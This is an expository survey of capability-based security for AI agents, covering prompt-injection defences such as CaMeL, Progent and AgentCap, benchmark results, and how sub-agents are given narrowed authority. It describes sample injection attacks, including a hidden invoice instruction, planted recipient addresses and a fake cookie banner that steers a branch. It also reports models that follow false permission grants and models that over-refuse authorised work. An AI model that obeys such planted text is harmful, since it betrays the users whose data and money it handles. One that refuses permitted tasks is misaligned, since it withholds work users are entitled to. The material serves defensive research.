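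Miller and colleagues concede that the myth contains some truth, because revocation ends the access a capability provided but leaves the capability itself in place. In *Paradigm Regained*, Miller and Shapiro trace the mistaken proofs to an assumption that access can change only when the arrangement of permissions changes. A caretaker leaves every permission in place and changes what one of them leads to. Caretakers also complicate auditing. Miller describes a proposal to give security officers a list of everyone with permission to use a resource, but the list would omit the sub-agent, whose permission is for the forwarder.

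A simple forwarder fails to revoke access if the object behind it gives out direct references to itself. A stronger version, the membrane, wraps every reference that passes through in either direction and turns all the wrappers off together. Revocation is also harder when the parts run on different machines, because the message that turns the switch off may never arrive. Miller recommends a switch that turns itself off if it loses contact with its owner for too long.

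### Keeping a stranger's program in

Confinement is the problem of running someone else's program on private data without letting the program pass the data on. The PDF skill poses this problem. Miller compares a confined program to a pocket calculator from a manufacturer the buyer doesn't trust. The buyer may doubt the calculator's sums but can safely enter private figures, because the calculator has no wires to carry them out.

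In software, references take the place of wires. The skill's author supplies only code, and the user's system creates the running skill from that code and whatever references the user chooses. By the rules above, the new skill can have no others. The mechanism that loads the code must not add any access. Java doesn't meet this requirement, because some built-in names lead to real authority and the person loading the code can't withhold them. The method also can't confine a skill that is already running on its author's server, since the user can't see what else it is connected to. Even for a skill loaded locally, Miller claims only to block overt communication, not covert signals such as changes in how long a program takes to run.

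The belief that capability systems can't confine programs comes largely from a 1984 argument by Earl Boebert. He imagined a secret program that may read from a public area of memory but not write to it, so that secrets can't leak out. A public program, which may write there, stores its own write capability in the public area. The secret program reads that capability and can then use it to write secrets to the public area.

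Miller and colleagues reply that this attack works only if capabilities can be passed wherever data can. Most capability systems keep the two separate, so a program can have the right to read data from an area without the right to take capabilities from it. They also find that Paul Karger wrote in 1988 of capability systems' "fundamental inability" to confine programs, but described in the same work how one such system, Hardy's KeyKOS, confined programs.

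The reply is convincing for programs on a single machine, but not for programs on a network. Separate machines can exchange only bits, and Miller accepts that nothing can prevent Boebert's attack where machines recognise each other only by secrets. This limit applies to agents on different servers that communicate in text.

Peter Gutmann (2015), a security researcher, objected to the myths paper in a mailing-list reply. He thought it used carefully chosen examples and offered theoretical solutions that need not work in practice. KeyKOS and its successors are evidence against part of this objection, since they were real systems that did what sceptics had called impossible. But mainstream operating systems kept their access lists, and an agent usually runs on one of those systems. Hardy himself warned that systems that added capabilities to older mechanisms sometimes had the disadvantages of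 both. Giving a skill a restricted mail function achieves little if the skill's script can read the mail password from a file.

### Other things called capabilities

The word has several other meanings in discussions of agents, and most of them offer none of the guarantees above.

A permission string such as `read:data` describes a kind of access, but it doesn't identify a particular file, and anyone can type it. It takes effect only when another part of the system looks up who has that permission, which is how an access list works. The "POSIX capabilities" in Unix-like systems are a fixed set of flags for broad administrative powers, such as changing the owner of any file on the computer. Developers also use "capability" for the tools a model can see, and many AI researchers use it for a model's abilities, such as writing an excellent phishing email, even if the model has no means of sending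 it.

Bearer tokens are closer to capabilities. A bearer token is a long, unguessable string that gives access to whoever presents it. Many of the access tokens that apps use are bearer tokens. A token that identifies one resource and permits one use of it does much of what a capability does. But a token is only data, so any program that can read it and send text can give it to anyone, whereas an object reference can be passed only between objects that are already connected.

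The difference is partly one of implementation. In *Comparing capability systems*, an exchange between Karp and Miller (2026), Mark Miller distinguishes the abstract model of access from the mechanism that implements it. Between machines, there may be no better mechanism than secret strings. Endo, a project that builds capability tools for JavaScript, relies on the language to make references unforgeable within a program. Between programs, it relies on encrypted connections and large random numbers. Tokens that one agent can narrow before passing them to another are part of the problem of delegation.

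### Working systems

Working systems have long used capabilities. The operating-system kernel seL4 uses them throughout and has formal proofs of its correctness. Capsicum adds them to FreeBSD, a Unix-like operating system, and WASI uses them to control what WebAssembly programs can access outside themselves.

Hardened JavaScript adapts JavaScript to the object-capability model. In ordinary JavaScript, any code can call the global function `fetch` to contact the internet, and can alter built-in objects that the rest of the program relies on. Endo describes three additions. The function `lockdown` freezes the shared built-in objects. The function `harden` freezes any other object, so its owner can share it without the recipients altering it. A `Compartment` runs code that can use only the globals and modules its creator supplies. The cryptocurrency wallet MetaMask uses these tools to contain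 plugins and third-party code. A related tool, LavaMoat, writes a policy based on what each third-party package appears to need. People then review the policy, so developers don't have to work out every grant by hand.

Endo Familiar is a recent attempt to give agents references instead of accounts. Kris Kowal, its technical lead, described it in a Hacker News discussion as software that acts for a user and helps them control and safely extend what their bots and apps can do. Endo also has a demonstration called the Pet Dæmon, in which people send, receive and use capabilities under names they can recognise. For example, a user could give a bot a reference named "March invoices" without giving it the password to the mail account.

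Kowal advises designers to assume that all the bots in a network share every capability any of them receives, and to make access revocable from the start. After that, he says, "it's a game of managing their introductions". This is sensible advice, but it gives up some of the theory's precision, because if every bot may end up with every capability, the useful boundary is around the whole group.

### Two capabilities in one model

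An assistant can cause harm without any reference being leaked or forged. Suppose the user also wants the assistant to answer a supplier's questions about payment. For this the assistant needs, and is given, a read-only handle to the month's invoices and a function that writes to that supplier. The supplier then asks what the other firms charge. If the assistant answers, the supplier learns its competitors' prices, although the assistant was allowed both to read the invoices and to write to the supplier.

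Tracing references would have shown that this could happen, because the model is connected to both the invoices and the supplier. But removing either connection would also prevent the legitimate work. Hardy's compiler could keep its two references apart because a programmer had specified what each was for. How this model uses its references depends on what it reads while running, including text written by the supplier.

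*DelegateGuard* (Tran-Truong, Vo and colleagues, 2026), which presents a capability system for agents that delegate work, proves that this limit is general. No capability check that ignores the content and quantity of the data can prevent a leak to an authorised destination that outsiders can observe. To stop the reply to the supplier, the system would have to detect that the prices in it came from other firms' invoices.

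## Enforcing capabilities around a language model

The model that writes the reply to the supplier is badly placed to detect that the prices came from other firms' invoices. It receives the user's request, the supplier's question and the invoices as one stream of text, and any of them may have changed its goal by the time it proposes a call. The same text may also distort its answer when it is asked whether the call is proper, and a second model that reads that text can be misled in the same way.

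Security engineers expect the component that approves or refuses each access to be right every time. A model can't meet that standard, because its output varies and nobody can prove that it will always follow a rule. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model correctly refuses 99% of forbidden requests, an attacker can exploit the other 1%. Better training reduces these failures but doesn't eliminate them. *Bounded Agents* (2026) cites a red-teaming exercise with 272,000 attacks in which all 13 frontier models followed injected instructions, at rates from 0.5% to 8.5%. Even a low failure rate matters when an attacker can send thousands of emails, so any check that must always work has to run outside the model.

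### Limits written into the prompt

The easier alternative is to tell the model what it may do and trust it to comply. *SudoBench* tests this with 135 pairs of authorised and unauthorised requests. A model passes a pair only if it gets both right, so a model that always refuses scores zero.

When the researchers wrote the session's permissions into the prompt and labelled each document with its author, the average pass rate of ten models rose from 5.8% to 49%, and the share of unauthorised requests they refused rose from 40% to 86%. About one unauthorised request in seven still went ahead. Grok 4.20 refused only 32% of unauthorised requests. GPT-5.4 and three other models refused at least 98%, but completed only 33% to 61% of the requests they should have carried out.

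Text in a prompt is also easy to imitate. When a document in the experiment contained a false author label or a false grant of permission, models followed it in 25 of 300 runs. DeepSeek V3.2 accepted 9 of 15 false grants.

The researchers also calculated what would have happened if the host had blocked every unauthorised call. Refusals would have been perfect, but the pass rate would have reached only 63%, because the models often failed to attempt authorised actions. In 22% of the failures that the researchers examined, the model had refused because the data seemed sensitive, regardless of its permissions. An outside check can therefore stop the unauthorised calls that an attacker exploits, but it can't make a model attempt the actions it is authorised to take.

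The host can enforce a list of permissions outside the model with a simple lookup. Checking whether a stranger's document prompted a tool call is harder, because the host has to track where the instruction came from. SudoBench audited OpenClaw and three related systems and found no check in any of them that links a tool call to the source of the text that prompted it.

### CaMeL

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google DeepMind published in 2025, avoids the problem by never showing strangers' text to the model that plans the task. Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues (2026), in *CaMeLoT*, an extension of the system, describe how it works:

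1. A planning model receives the user's request and writes the whole task as a program in a restricted form of Python.
2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program and makes the tool calls.
3. Where a step requires understanding a text, the interpreter gives the text to a second, quarantined model that has no tools. The answer goes into a variable, and the planner never sees it.
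4. The interpreter labels each value with its sources and with the people who may read it. A value computed from other values inherits their labels.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter runs a policy, a short Python function that looks at the tool, its arguments and their labels, and either allows or denies the call.

For the invoice task, the planner might write something like this:

```
total = 0
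for message in search_mail("invoice", month="March"):
    total = total + quarantined("Amount due?", message, Number)
send_mail(to="accounts@example.com", body=total)
```

If one invoice contains the hidden order to forward the mailbox, the order may completely mislead the quarantined model that reads it, but that model can still only return a number. The planner finished writing the program before the invoice was opened, and no line of the program forwards mail, so the interpreter has no forbidden call to block.

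If the user says only that the accountant's address is somewhere in the March emails, the program needs an extra line in which the quarantined model finds it. An attacker can send an email claiming that the accountant has a new address. Here the call to `send_mail` is part of the plan, but its recipient comes from an email, so a policy that accepts only recipients from the user's request or address book refuses the call. The policy would also refuse the accountant's real address if the program had found it this way, because it checks where a value came from, not whether the value is correct.

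The label on a price from another firm's invoice might list only the user and that firm as permitted readers, so a policy can stop the price from going to the supplier. But if the quarantined model reads every invoice before drafting the reply, the draft carries the restrictions of all of them, and the interpreter blocks it even if it reveals nothing about other firms. The program therefore has to select the supplier's own invoices before the model drafts anything.

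Debenedetti and colleagues call these labels capabilities. But a label doesn't grant access to anything, so CaMeL is closer to information-flow control, an older technique for tracking where data may go.

CaMeL can't stop a false invoice from producing a false total, since the amounts have to come from the invoices. Nikolaou and colleagues give an example of a stricter payment rule that bars both the recipient and the amount from being derived from untrusted content. This rule would stop a thief from inflating a bill, but it would also stop the assistant from using the amount on any bill to pay it. For each tool, someone has to weigh the risk of fraud against the loss of usefulness.

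### Progent

CaMeL requires developers to rebuild the agent, whereas *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual loop, in which one model reads everything and proposes calls. Progent adds a separate program that checks each call against rules about tool names and arguments. For the invoice task, one rule would allow `send_mail` when `to` equals the accountant's address. Rules that forbid a call take precedence over rules that allow one, and Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

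In Progent, a language model writes the first rules from the user's request alone, before it reads any outside text. After a tool call, it may propose new rules based on the result, which could contain an attack. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that settles logical questions exactly, to compare the new rules with the current ones. A new policy P′ takes effect automatically only when A(P′) ⊆ A(P), where A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows. An update that would allow any new call needs approval, as only 6% of updates did in the researchers' tests.

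If the hidden line leads the assistant to propose a message to a thief, no rule matches, so Progent returns an error and reminds the model of the user's task. The attack might also cause the rule-writing model to add the thief's address, but the solver would flag this as an expansion.

The weak point is the person or mechanism that approves expanded permissions. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warns that hostile tool results may lead the update mechanism to relax the rules, and that people make mistakes when they write policies by hand. Progent's rules also check only an argument's value, not its source, so a rule that allows mail to any address will let the assistant use an address planted in an invoice.

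### AgentCap

AgentCap (Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao, 2026) also checks calls from an ordinary agent, but it considers where protected arguments came from. The agent has no standing permission to use a tool. For each call, it requests a token and declares an intent from a fixed list, such as `pay_bill`. AgentCap issues the token only if the policy permits that intent for the tool, the protected arguments have an acceptable origin, the agent has completed any required earlier steps, and the token wouldn't give it a forbidden combination of powers. In the sample banking policy, a token to send money lasts 30 seconds and covers one call. A gateway verifies the token before the call reaches the MCP server.

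The declared intent adds little protection by itself, since a misled model can declare whichever permitted intent suits the attack. The origin check matters more. AgentCap records the source of each value and refuses a protected argument if only untrusted text supports it. In the invoice task, the accountant's address passes because it appears in the user's request, but the thief's appears only in an invoice, so the agent gets no token to write to that address.

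AgentCap also gives each agent a trust score t between 0 and 1, which starts at 0.8. By default, a refusal or other anomaly multiplies the score by 0.7, and a normal outcome raises it to t + 0.01(1 − t). The sample policy issues tokens for sending money only if the score is at least 0.8. A single refusal lowers the score from 0.8 to 0.56, and the agent then needs 79 normal outcomes in a row to get back to 0.8. An attacker who can't steal money could therefore stop the agent from paying its bills by triggering a refusal.

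### Who writes the policy

CaMeL, Progent and AgentCap all shift the difficulty from making an agent obey limits to choosing those limits. CaMeL requires developers to write a policy function for each sensitive tool, Progent relies mostly on a model to write its policies, and Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote AgentCap's policies by hand.

Christodorescu and colleagues give the example of a user who tells an agent to comment on issue 745 in a software project. The agent needs permission only to write in one comment box. The user then asks for a summary of the same issue, which requires different permissions. By now the agent's context contains text that strangers wrote on the page, and this text could mislead a model that uses the context to write the new permission policy. Clearing the context first would be safe, but the agent would lose what it had learned.

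### Results on AgentDojo

AgentDojo, the standard benchmark for these defences, has 97 ordinary tasks in four simulated settings: an office workspace, Slack, banking and travel. It plants attackers' instructions in the content that tools return, then measures how often the agent carries them out and how often it completes the user's task. Researchers usually run either 629 or 949 combinations of task and attack. The tasks are fairly simple, and CaMeL's plans for them average about five tool calls, according to *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026).

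In Progent's original evaluation, which used GPT-4o, attack success fell from 39.9% to 1.0% and the agent completed about as many tasks as before. The researchers approved every expansion automatically to simulate a careless user. They also left out two travel attacks that only steer the agent towards a different legitimate hotel.

Other groups have since tested the 2025 designs again. Hempel, Loose and colleagues (2026), in *KAIROS*, compared both with their own system, with CaMeL's policies switched on. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao compared AgentCap with Progent and restored the two travel attacks. All figures are percentages:

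| Test | Agent's model | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks done, no attack | Tasks done, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hempel and colleagues | GPT-4.1 | None | 47.0 | 82.7 | 59.8 |
| | | Progent | 11.5 | 78.2 | 57.6 |
| | | CaMeL | 0.2 | 38.0 | 40.7 |
| Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao | GPT-4o | None | 45.6 | 81.4 | 73.6 |
| | | Progent | about 5 | 68.0 | 59.6 |
| | | AgentCap | 5.1 | 78.4 | 74.9 |

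CaMeL stopped nearly every attack but completed fewer than half of the tasks. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a similar pattern, with no successful attacks and 29.9% of tasks completed. These tests somewhat understate how useful CaMeL would be in practice, because nobody was available in Hempel and colleagues' runs to approve a blocked call, which a real user could often do quickly.

Part of the loss in task success also comes from weak planners. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested CaMeL on teams of agents doing professional tasks. CaMeL lowered the success rate by 21.6 percentage points on average across five models, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5. The tests used no policies on data, so these figures don't include any further losses from such policies blocking tasks.

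Progent's results vary much more. Attacks succeeded against it 1.0% of the time in the original paper, 3.8% in *SecureClaw*, about 5% in the AgentCap comparison and 11.5% in Hempel and colleagues' test. *Bounded Agents* measured 0% with hand-written policies. The models and the sets of attacks differed, but the enforcement code applies its rules the same way every time, so I think much of the spread comes from the quality of the rules.

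AgentCap did better still with a newer model, GPT-5.4, cutting attack success from 33.2% to zero. The agent completed 75.0% of tasks under attack, compared with 75.7% without the defence. But the comparison favours AgentCap, because Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao wrote its policies after reading the benchmark's task descriptions, and an operator can't read users' requests in advance. They also ran each test only once and didn't try attackers who adapt to the defence. Some of the attacks that still succeeded with GPT-4o used arguments that the policy didn't protect, or came through fields that it didn't label.

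AgentDojo is becoming too easy. In a version that Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted for teams of agents, GPT-5.5 resisted all 949 attacks without any defence. They warn that this may reflect the benchmark's particular attacks rather than immunity to stronger ones. AutoDojo is a harder extension in which a language model rewrites each injection over six rounds. With an older model as the agent, its attacks succeeded 52.4% of the time without a defence and 8.8% of the time against KAIROS. The attacks that got past KAIROS targeted tasks in which the user had told the agent to follow a document.

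### Plans that depend on what the agent reads

A user might reasonably ask an assistant to do whatever Alice's email says. CaMeL can't plan this task because the steps are in the email, which its planner isn't allowed to read. For this reason, Hempel and colleagues left CaMeL out of their comparison on AgentDyn, a benchmark of 60 open-ended tasks. On AgentDyn, an agent using Progent completed 5.8% of tasks under attack, compared with 55.5% for an undefended agent.

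Progent can handle such a request in principle. Its first rules allow the assistant only to find Alice's email. If the email contains a request for a summary of recent Slack messages, the rule-writing model proposes the extra tools and the user approves them. This works if someone is there to approve them and can tell Alice's instructions from an attacker's.

Another system, Fides, calls the planner again after every step but hides the tool results from it. This gives the planner more chances to adjust but uses more tokens. When Foerster and colleagues applied Fides and CaMeL to agents that operate a computer through its screen, Fides used 29.6 times as many tokens as an undefended agent, and CaMeL used 1.88 times as many. Hiding the results also doesn't help when they contain the steps the agent has to follow.

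Better labels wouldn't fully solve this problem. The user gave Alice some authority by telling the assistant to follow her email, but a label that correctly identifies her as the author doesn't show how much. The user or operator has to set a limit, for example by allowing her emails to lead to messages inside the company but not to payments.

### Harm through text shown to the user

A check on tool calls doesn't cover what the assistant tells the user. For example, a forged invoice could lead the assistant to report that a supplier has changed its bank account. The user then makes the payment, and the assistant never calls a tool. Progent excludes attacks on text output from its scope, and some of the attacks that AgentCap missed were of this kind.

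It can be hard to decide whether such text counts as an attack. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) describes an AgentDojo task in which the user asks for a booking at one hotel and an attacker plants praise for another in the reviews. The agent booked the right hotel but quoted the reviews in its answer, and AgentDojo counted this as a successful attack because the second hotel's name appeared. A user who asked to see the reviews would probably disagree, but the false bank details could reach the user the same way. An interpreter that tracks where text comes from could at least show the user which sentences came from a stranger.

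### Agents that work through a screen

All three designs assume calls like `send_mail(to, body)`, whose arguments have meanings that a policy can use. An agent that operates a computer through its screen makes calls like `click(412, 230)`, which might open a menu or confirm a payment depending on what is displayed, so a rule about coordinates can't distinguish these actions.

Foerster and colleagues adapted CaMeL to these agents. Since the planner can't see the screen, it writes a program with branches for every situation it can predict, such as a login page or a cookie banner. The programs average 213 lines and 41 tool calls, compared with 52 lines and 5 calls on AgentDojo. They report that the system keeps up to 57% of a frontier model's performance when a task counts as done if any of five attempts succeeds. With one attempt, the figure was 28%.

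An attacker can't add a step to such a program but can influence which branch it takes. The researchers call this branch steering. They put a fake cookie banner in an advertisement. The program had a branch for dismissing cookie banners, the quarantined model supplied the coordinates of the fake one, and the agent clicked through to the attacker's site. Every action was in the approved plan. The researchers added two checks, one comparing the screenshot with the page's underlying code and one using a second model to confirm the first model's observations, but still found attacks that got past both.

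For agents that work in a web browser, it may be better to check the requests that the browser sends to websites than to check clicks. Christodorescu and colleagues describe ceLLMate, which applies its policies to these requests. Whatever the agent clicks, the browser has to send a request to post a comment or make a payment, and a policy can examine that request much as it would a typed call. Desktop programs often have no common point where a policy can check their actions in this way.

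## Passing authority to sub-agents

The policies described so far mostly govern the calls of a single agent. An orchestrator also starts sub-agents, and each needs some authority to do its part of the task. Delegation means passing on this authority.

Some agents delegate with hardly any limits. Cai, Zhang and Hei (2026), in *When Child Inherits*, attacked a standard installation of OpenClaw and found that its sub-agents could inherit the parent agent's whole memory and use resources their role didn't require. A sub-agent could also shut down another that the same parent had started.

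### The narrowing rule

A safer system applies attenuation at every hand-off, so a parent can pass on only rights that it holds. The child's grant must lie within the parent's for every resource, operation, limit and expiry time.

Write a grant as g = (P, b, e, d). P is the set of permitted pairs of operation and resource, b is the number of calls, e is the expiry time, and d is how many more times someone may hand the authority on. A child's grant g′ lies within g, written g′ ⊑ g, if

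P′ ⊆ P, b′ ≤ b, e′ ≤ e and d′ < d.

Suppose the orchestrator in the invoice task starts a sub-agent to read the attachments. One invoice turns out to be a poor scan, so the sub-agent starts a specialist to read it:

| Holder | Permitted operations | Calls | Expires | Hand-offs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator | Read March mail; send to the accountant | 60 | 18:00 | 2 |
| Reading sub-agent | Read the March invoices | 40 | 17:30 | 1 |
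| Scan specialist | Read `invoice-31.pdf` | 2 | 17:10 | 0 |

The grant in each row lies within the one above it. This relation is transitive, so a checker only has to compare adjacent rows to confirm that the specialist's grant also lies within the orchestrator's. If a hidden instruction leads the reading sub-agent to offer the specialist permission to write to the accountant, the checker rejects the grant because the sub-agent doesn't have that permission itself, even though the orchestrator does.

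Systems differ in how they apply the rule. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao use a stricter version in AgentCap, where a child's token must keep the parent's operation and resource, and only the limits can shrink. A parent therefore can't narrow a token for a whole mailbox to a single message. In *Bounded Agents*, software outside the model computes the child's permissions as the overlap between the parent's permissions and those of the child's role, so the child doesn't receive any permissions the parent requests beyond that overlap.

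The rule fails if the sub-agent has another source of authority. Surapani and colleagues describe an orchestrator that may only summarise invoices but forwards a planted payment request to a finance sub-agent. The payment goes through because the request didn't include the read-only limit and the payment tool received a valid credential. To prevent this, the system has to check the final action against the permissions of the user and every agent in the chain.

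### Tokens that holders can narrow

An ordinary OAuth access token is a poor way to carry such a grant. The orchestrator can't edit the token without invalidating it, so it has to pass on the token with all its permissions. The scan specialist could then read all the March mail and write to the accountant.

Macaroons, which Birgisson, Politz and colleagues (2014) introduced in *Macaroons*, let any holder narrow a token without asking the service that issued it. They rely on a keyed hash called HMAC, which turns a key and a message into a short string. Nobody can compute the string without the key, or work backwards from the string to the key. In the invoice task, the mail service has a secret key K:

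1. The service picks an identifier, id, which stands for the orchestrator's grant. It computes s₀ = HMAC(K, id) and gives the orchestrator id and s₀.
2. The orchestrator writes a restriction, c₁: "read March invoices only, before 17:30". It computes s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁) and gives the reading sub-agent id, c₁ and s₁, but keeps s₀ to itself.
3. The sub-agent writes c₂: "`invoice-31.pdf` only, before 17:10". It computes s₂ = HMAC(s₁, c₂) and gives the specialist id, c₁, c₂ and s₂.
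4. The specialist sends all four with its request. The service recomputes the chain from K, checks that the result equals s₂, and checks that the request satisfies both restrictions.

The specialist can't remove c₂, because it would then have to present s₁, which it never received and can't work out from s₂. It can add a line such as "may send mail", but the service treats every line as a further condition, so the new line grants no permission.

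A restriction can also require proof from another service, such as proof that the user has just confirmed a payment. The holder then has to fetch a second macaroon from that service and present both.

The hash chain enforces only part of the table above. A holder can copy a macaroon, so the service has to count calls itself, and the chain doesn't show whether a holder has passed a copy to someone else.

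OAuth has its own remedy, token exchange, in which the orchestrator returns to the authorisation server and asks for a narrower token:

| | Token passed whole | Token exchange | Macaroon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can narrow it | Nobody | The authorisation server | Any holder |
| Extra request per hand-off | None | One | None |
| Who can verify it | Any service that accepts the token | Any service that accepts the token | Only a service that has the secret key |

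*CAPMAS* (Veski, Guerraoui and Froelicher, 2026) describes a macaroon system for teams of agents and compares it with token exchange. Adding one restriction took 0.01 milliseconds with macaroons and 0.30 with token exchange. The difference hardly matters at present, because a full request in the prototype took 10.8 seconds, about 10 of which were spent on the language model. The services also contact a central server to verify each macaroon, so the only requests that macaroons save are those for narrower tokens.

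A more useful feature of CAPMAS is that the server refuses a request if any agent forgets to list the permissions it is passing on. Every agent must write such a list, and the server allows only what appears in all of them. A system in which agents list only what they forbid would let the request through.

### Protocols and drafts

MCP's authorisation specification covers how a client uses OAuth to get access to a server and how the server checks that a token was meant for it. Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao point out that the specification doesn't standardise checks on the purpose of a call, the source of its arguments or forbidden combinations of permissions.

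Several proposals would add delegation to OAuth. *Attenuating Authorization Tokens for Agentic Delegation Chains* (Niyikiza, 2026) describes a token that lists the tools an agent may call and the arguments it may use. A holder can derive a token with equal or narrower permissions offline, and any service that has the issuer's public key can verify the chain. *Agent Delegation Chain* (Asor, 2026) proposes a similar design and explains that macaroons don't suffice because everyone who verifies one needs the secret key, which can also create new ones. *Chain Delegation for OAuth 2.0 Access Tokens* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) focuses on recording each hand-off so that auditors can trace it.

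All of these are Internet-Drafts, which anyone can submit to the body that standardises internet protocols. No working group has adopted Niyikiza's draft.

In a reply on the OAuth mailing list, Neil (2026) asked what would stop a sub-agent from replaying a parent token from the chain in Niyikiza's design, since deriving a narrower token leaves the parent token valid. A macaroon avoids this problem because the child never receives the parent's final hash. *OAuth 2.0 Delegated Authorization* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) binds each token to its holder's private key, so a copied parent token is useless without the parent's key.

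### How orchestrators choose grants

Even with perfect tokens, the orchestrator still has to decide what to put in them. The narrowing rule allows it to pass on nearly everything it holds. *ClawArena-Team* (Xiong, Ji and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models make this choice.

The benchmark has 41 scenarios with 258 rounds of questions, in fields such as law, medicine and engineering. The model under test acts as the manager. It can read only text and has direct access to only part of the workspace, so it has to create sub-agents and give each one a set of tools and file paths. The sub-agents always run on the same small group of models, so differences in the results come from the manager. The system already limits each grant to the manager's own paths, so any excess access the manager grants still complies with the narrowing rule.

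Xiong and colleagues measured the share of granted files that each sub-agent opened and the share of granted tools that it used. Claude Fable 5 had the best file score of the twelve managers, at 49.2%, so its sub-agents typically received about twice as many files as they opened. Managers did much better on the simpler rule of not giving editing tools to read-only sub-agents, which eleven of the twelve followed at least 92% of the time.

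These figures measure what sub-agents used, which may differ from what they needed. A sub-agent might need access to a whole folder to find one document, for example. The managers also withheld files that sub-agents tried to open. Among the capable managers, the average number of these attempts per sub-agent ranged from 0.48 under GPT-5.5 to 5.78 under DeepSeek V4 Pro. Some attempts may have been aimless, but it seems likely that managers often granted access to the wrong files as well as to too many. Each model had only one run, so small differences between managers mean little.

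### Learning grants from skills

Training a model to choose better grants requires examples of good ones. A record of a successful task shows which files a sub-agent opened, but not which it needed. *From Procedures to Permissions* (2026) takes this information from skills, whose instructions often specify the tools and files for each step:

1. A model, GLM-5.2, reads a skill and writes a task, together with a procedure that lists the tools and files each step requires.
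2. The same model carries out the task with the procedure in view, and creates sub-agents with matching permissions.
3. A model acting as judge discards runs that failed, broke their access limits or didn't really use the skill. It kept 2,871 of 4,413.
4. The researchers remove the procedure from the surviving examples and train a smaller model on them, so that the model learns to work out the grants from the task alone.

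They trained Qwen3.5-35B-A3B this way and tested it on ClawArena-Team. For comparison, they trained copies of the model on equal amounts of data from Chain-of-Agents, which teaches agents to collaborate, and ToolMind, which teaches tool use. All figures are percentages:

| Manager | Tasks completed | Granted tools used | Granted files opened |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, original | 45.0 | 59.9 | 35.4 |
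| Trained on Chain-of-Agents data | 48.1 | 55.2 | 22.4 |
| Trained on ToolMind data | 46.5 | 42.3 | 24.1 |
| Trained on skill-based data | 56.6 | 73.3 | 59.5 |
| Claude Fable 5, for reference | 74.4 | 76.4 | 49.2 |

The trained model granted files more precisely than Claude Fable 5, though it completed far fewer tasks. Its tighter grants didn't make it less successful than the original model. In one satellite-image scenario, the original model gave an image analyst a whole folder and three tools, while the trained model gave it two images, a metadata file and one tool for reading them. The trained model answered all five rounds correctly, compared with four for the original.

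Training on ordinary agent data made the models grant permissions more loosely, although they completed slightly more tasks. Developers who train only for task success may therefore get orchestrators that grant too many permissions.

The written procedure and the judge's filtering both improved precision on files. It fell from 59.5% to 38.3% when the teacher worked without the procedure, and to 30.5% when the researchers kept a random selection of runs instead of the ones the judge chose. A second model agreed with the judge on 91 of 100 sampled runs, but agreement between two models is weak evidence that either is right.

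### Sub-agents that pool their permissions

One supplier's prices can also leak to another supplier when the orchestrator lets one sub-agent read every invoice and a second sub-agent write to suppliers. Both grants satisfy the narrowing rule, but the first sub-agent may be able to send the prices to the second as text.

Narrowing stops the children of one parent from pooling their permissions to gain one that the parent lacked, because if P₁ ⊆ P and P₂ ⊆ P, then P₁ ∪ P₂ ⊆ P. But it can't prevent harm from a combination of permissions that the parent already held. Nor does it limit what sub-agents with different parents can do together, such as one from finance and one from sales that share a message channel.

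*Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) defines the general failure in which a system authorises every step but the steps together violate its overall policy. One response is to forbid dangerous combinations of permissions, as AgentCap does. A separate program checks AgentCap policies before they take effect. For a customer-service policy with eight permissions, the program examined all 28 pairs and listed six as forbidden. It also found two conflicting rules that together made it impossible to delete a customer.

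A ban on combinations also blocks legitimate work that needs both permissions, as in the supplier example, so checking the combined result is more precise. In *Deny Without Disabling*, Zhang, Lyu and colleagues (2026) ran controlled experiments in which agents contributed pieces of information that were harmless separately but enabled a prohibited use together. Reviewing the combined result reduced the share of prohibited uses that went ahead from 86.0% to zero, and the agents still delivered everything they were authorised to. Pooling therefore requires controlling information flow as well as granting narrow permissions.

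### Text that returns to the parent

Narrowing permissions at each hand-off works well against a hijacked sub-agent. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) tests a small program outside the model that issues a narrower, short-lived token at each hand-off and checks every tool call. The program blocked four attacks that had succeeded on the default system, including a hijacked sub-agent and a stolen token.

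A sub-agent can still cause harm without exceeding its permissions. The narrowing rule only compares permissions, so it can't stop the sub-agent that reads invoices from passing an invoice's hidden instruction to an orchestrator that is allowed to send email. This calls for the same defenses as any untrusted text, such as letting the sub-agent return only a number.

Cai and colleagues warn that every sub-agent that inherits its parent's memory also receives any hostile instruction planted there. They propose giving each sub-agent only the part of the memory that its role requires.

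### Budgets that add up to too much

AgentCap's delegation rule requires each sub-agent's budget to be no larger than its parent's (b′ ≤ b), but it doesn't limit the sum of the sub-agents' budgets. An orchestrator that may spend $1,000 can therefore start three sub-agents with a limit of $600 each, which together can spend $1,800.

The missing condition concerns the total. *Retrieval-Conditioned Topology Selection with Provable Budget Conservation for Multi-Agent Code Generation* (2026) requires that

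c + b₁ + b₂ + … + bₙ ≤ b,

where c is what the parent spends itself and b₁ to bₙ are its children's budgets. If the orchestrator spends $100, its sub-agents can share at most $900. When every parent in the tree obeys this condition, the whole tree stays within the first budget, however many levels it has.

Software can enforce the condition by subtracting each child's allowance from the parent's when it creates the child. *Concordat* (2026), a toolkit for building agents, does this, but an early version accepted negative amounts. A parent with $1,000 could give a child −$500 and end up with $1,500. The next version fixed the error.

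Refunds are harder to get right. *Fault-Tolerant Budget Conservation in Distributed Multi-Agent Delegation* (2026) describes a controller that gets no response from a sub-agent, treats it as crashed and returns its allowance to the parent. If the sub-agent was only slow, it may still complete its payment after the parent has spent the same money. A refund is safe only once the sub-agent can no longer spend, for example because its token has expired.

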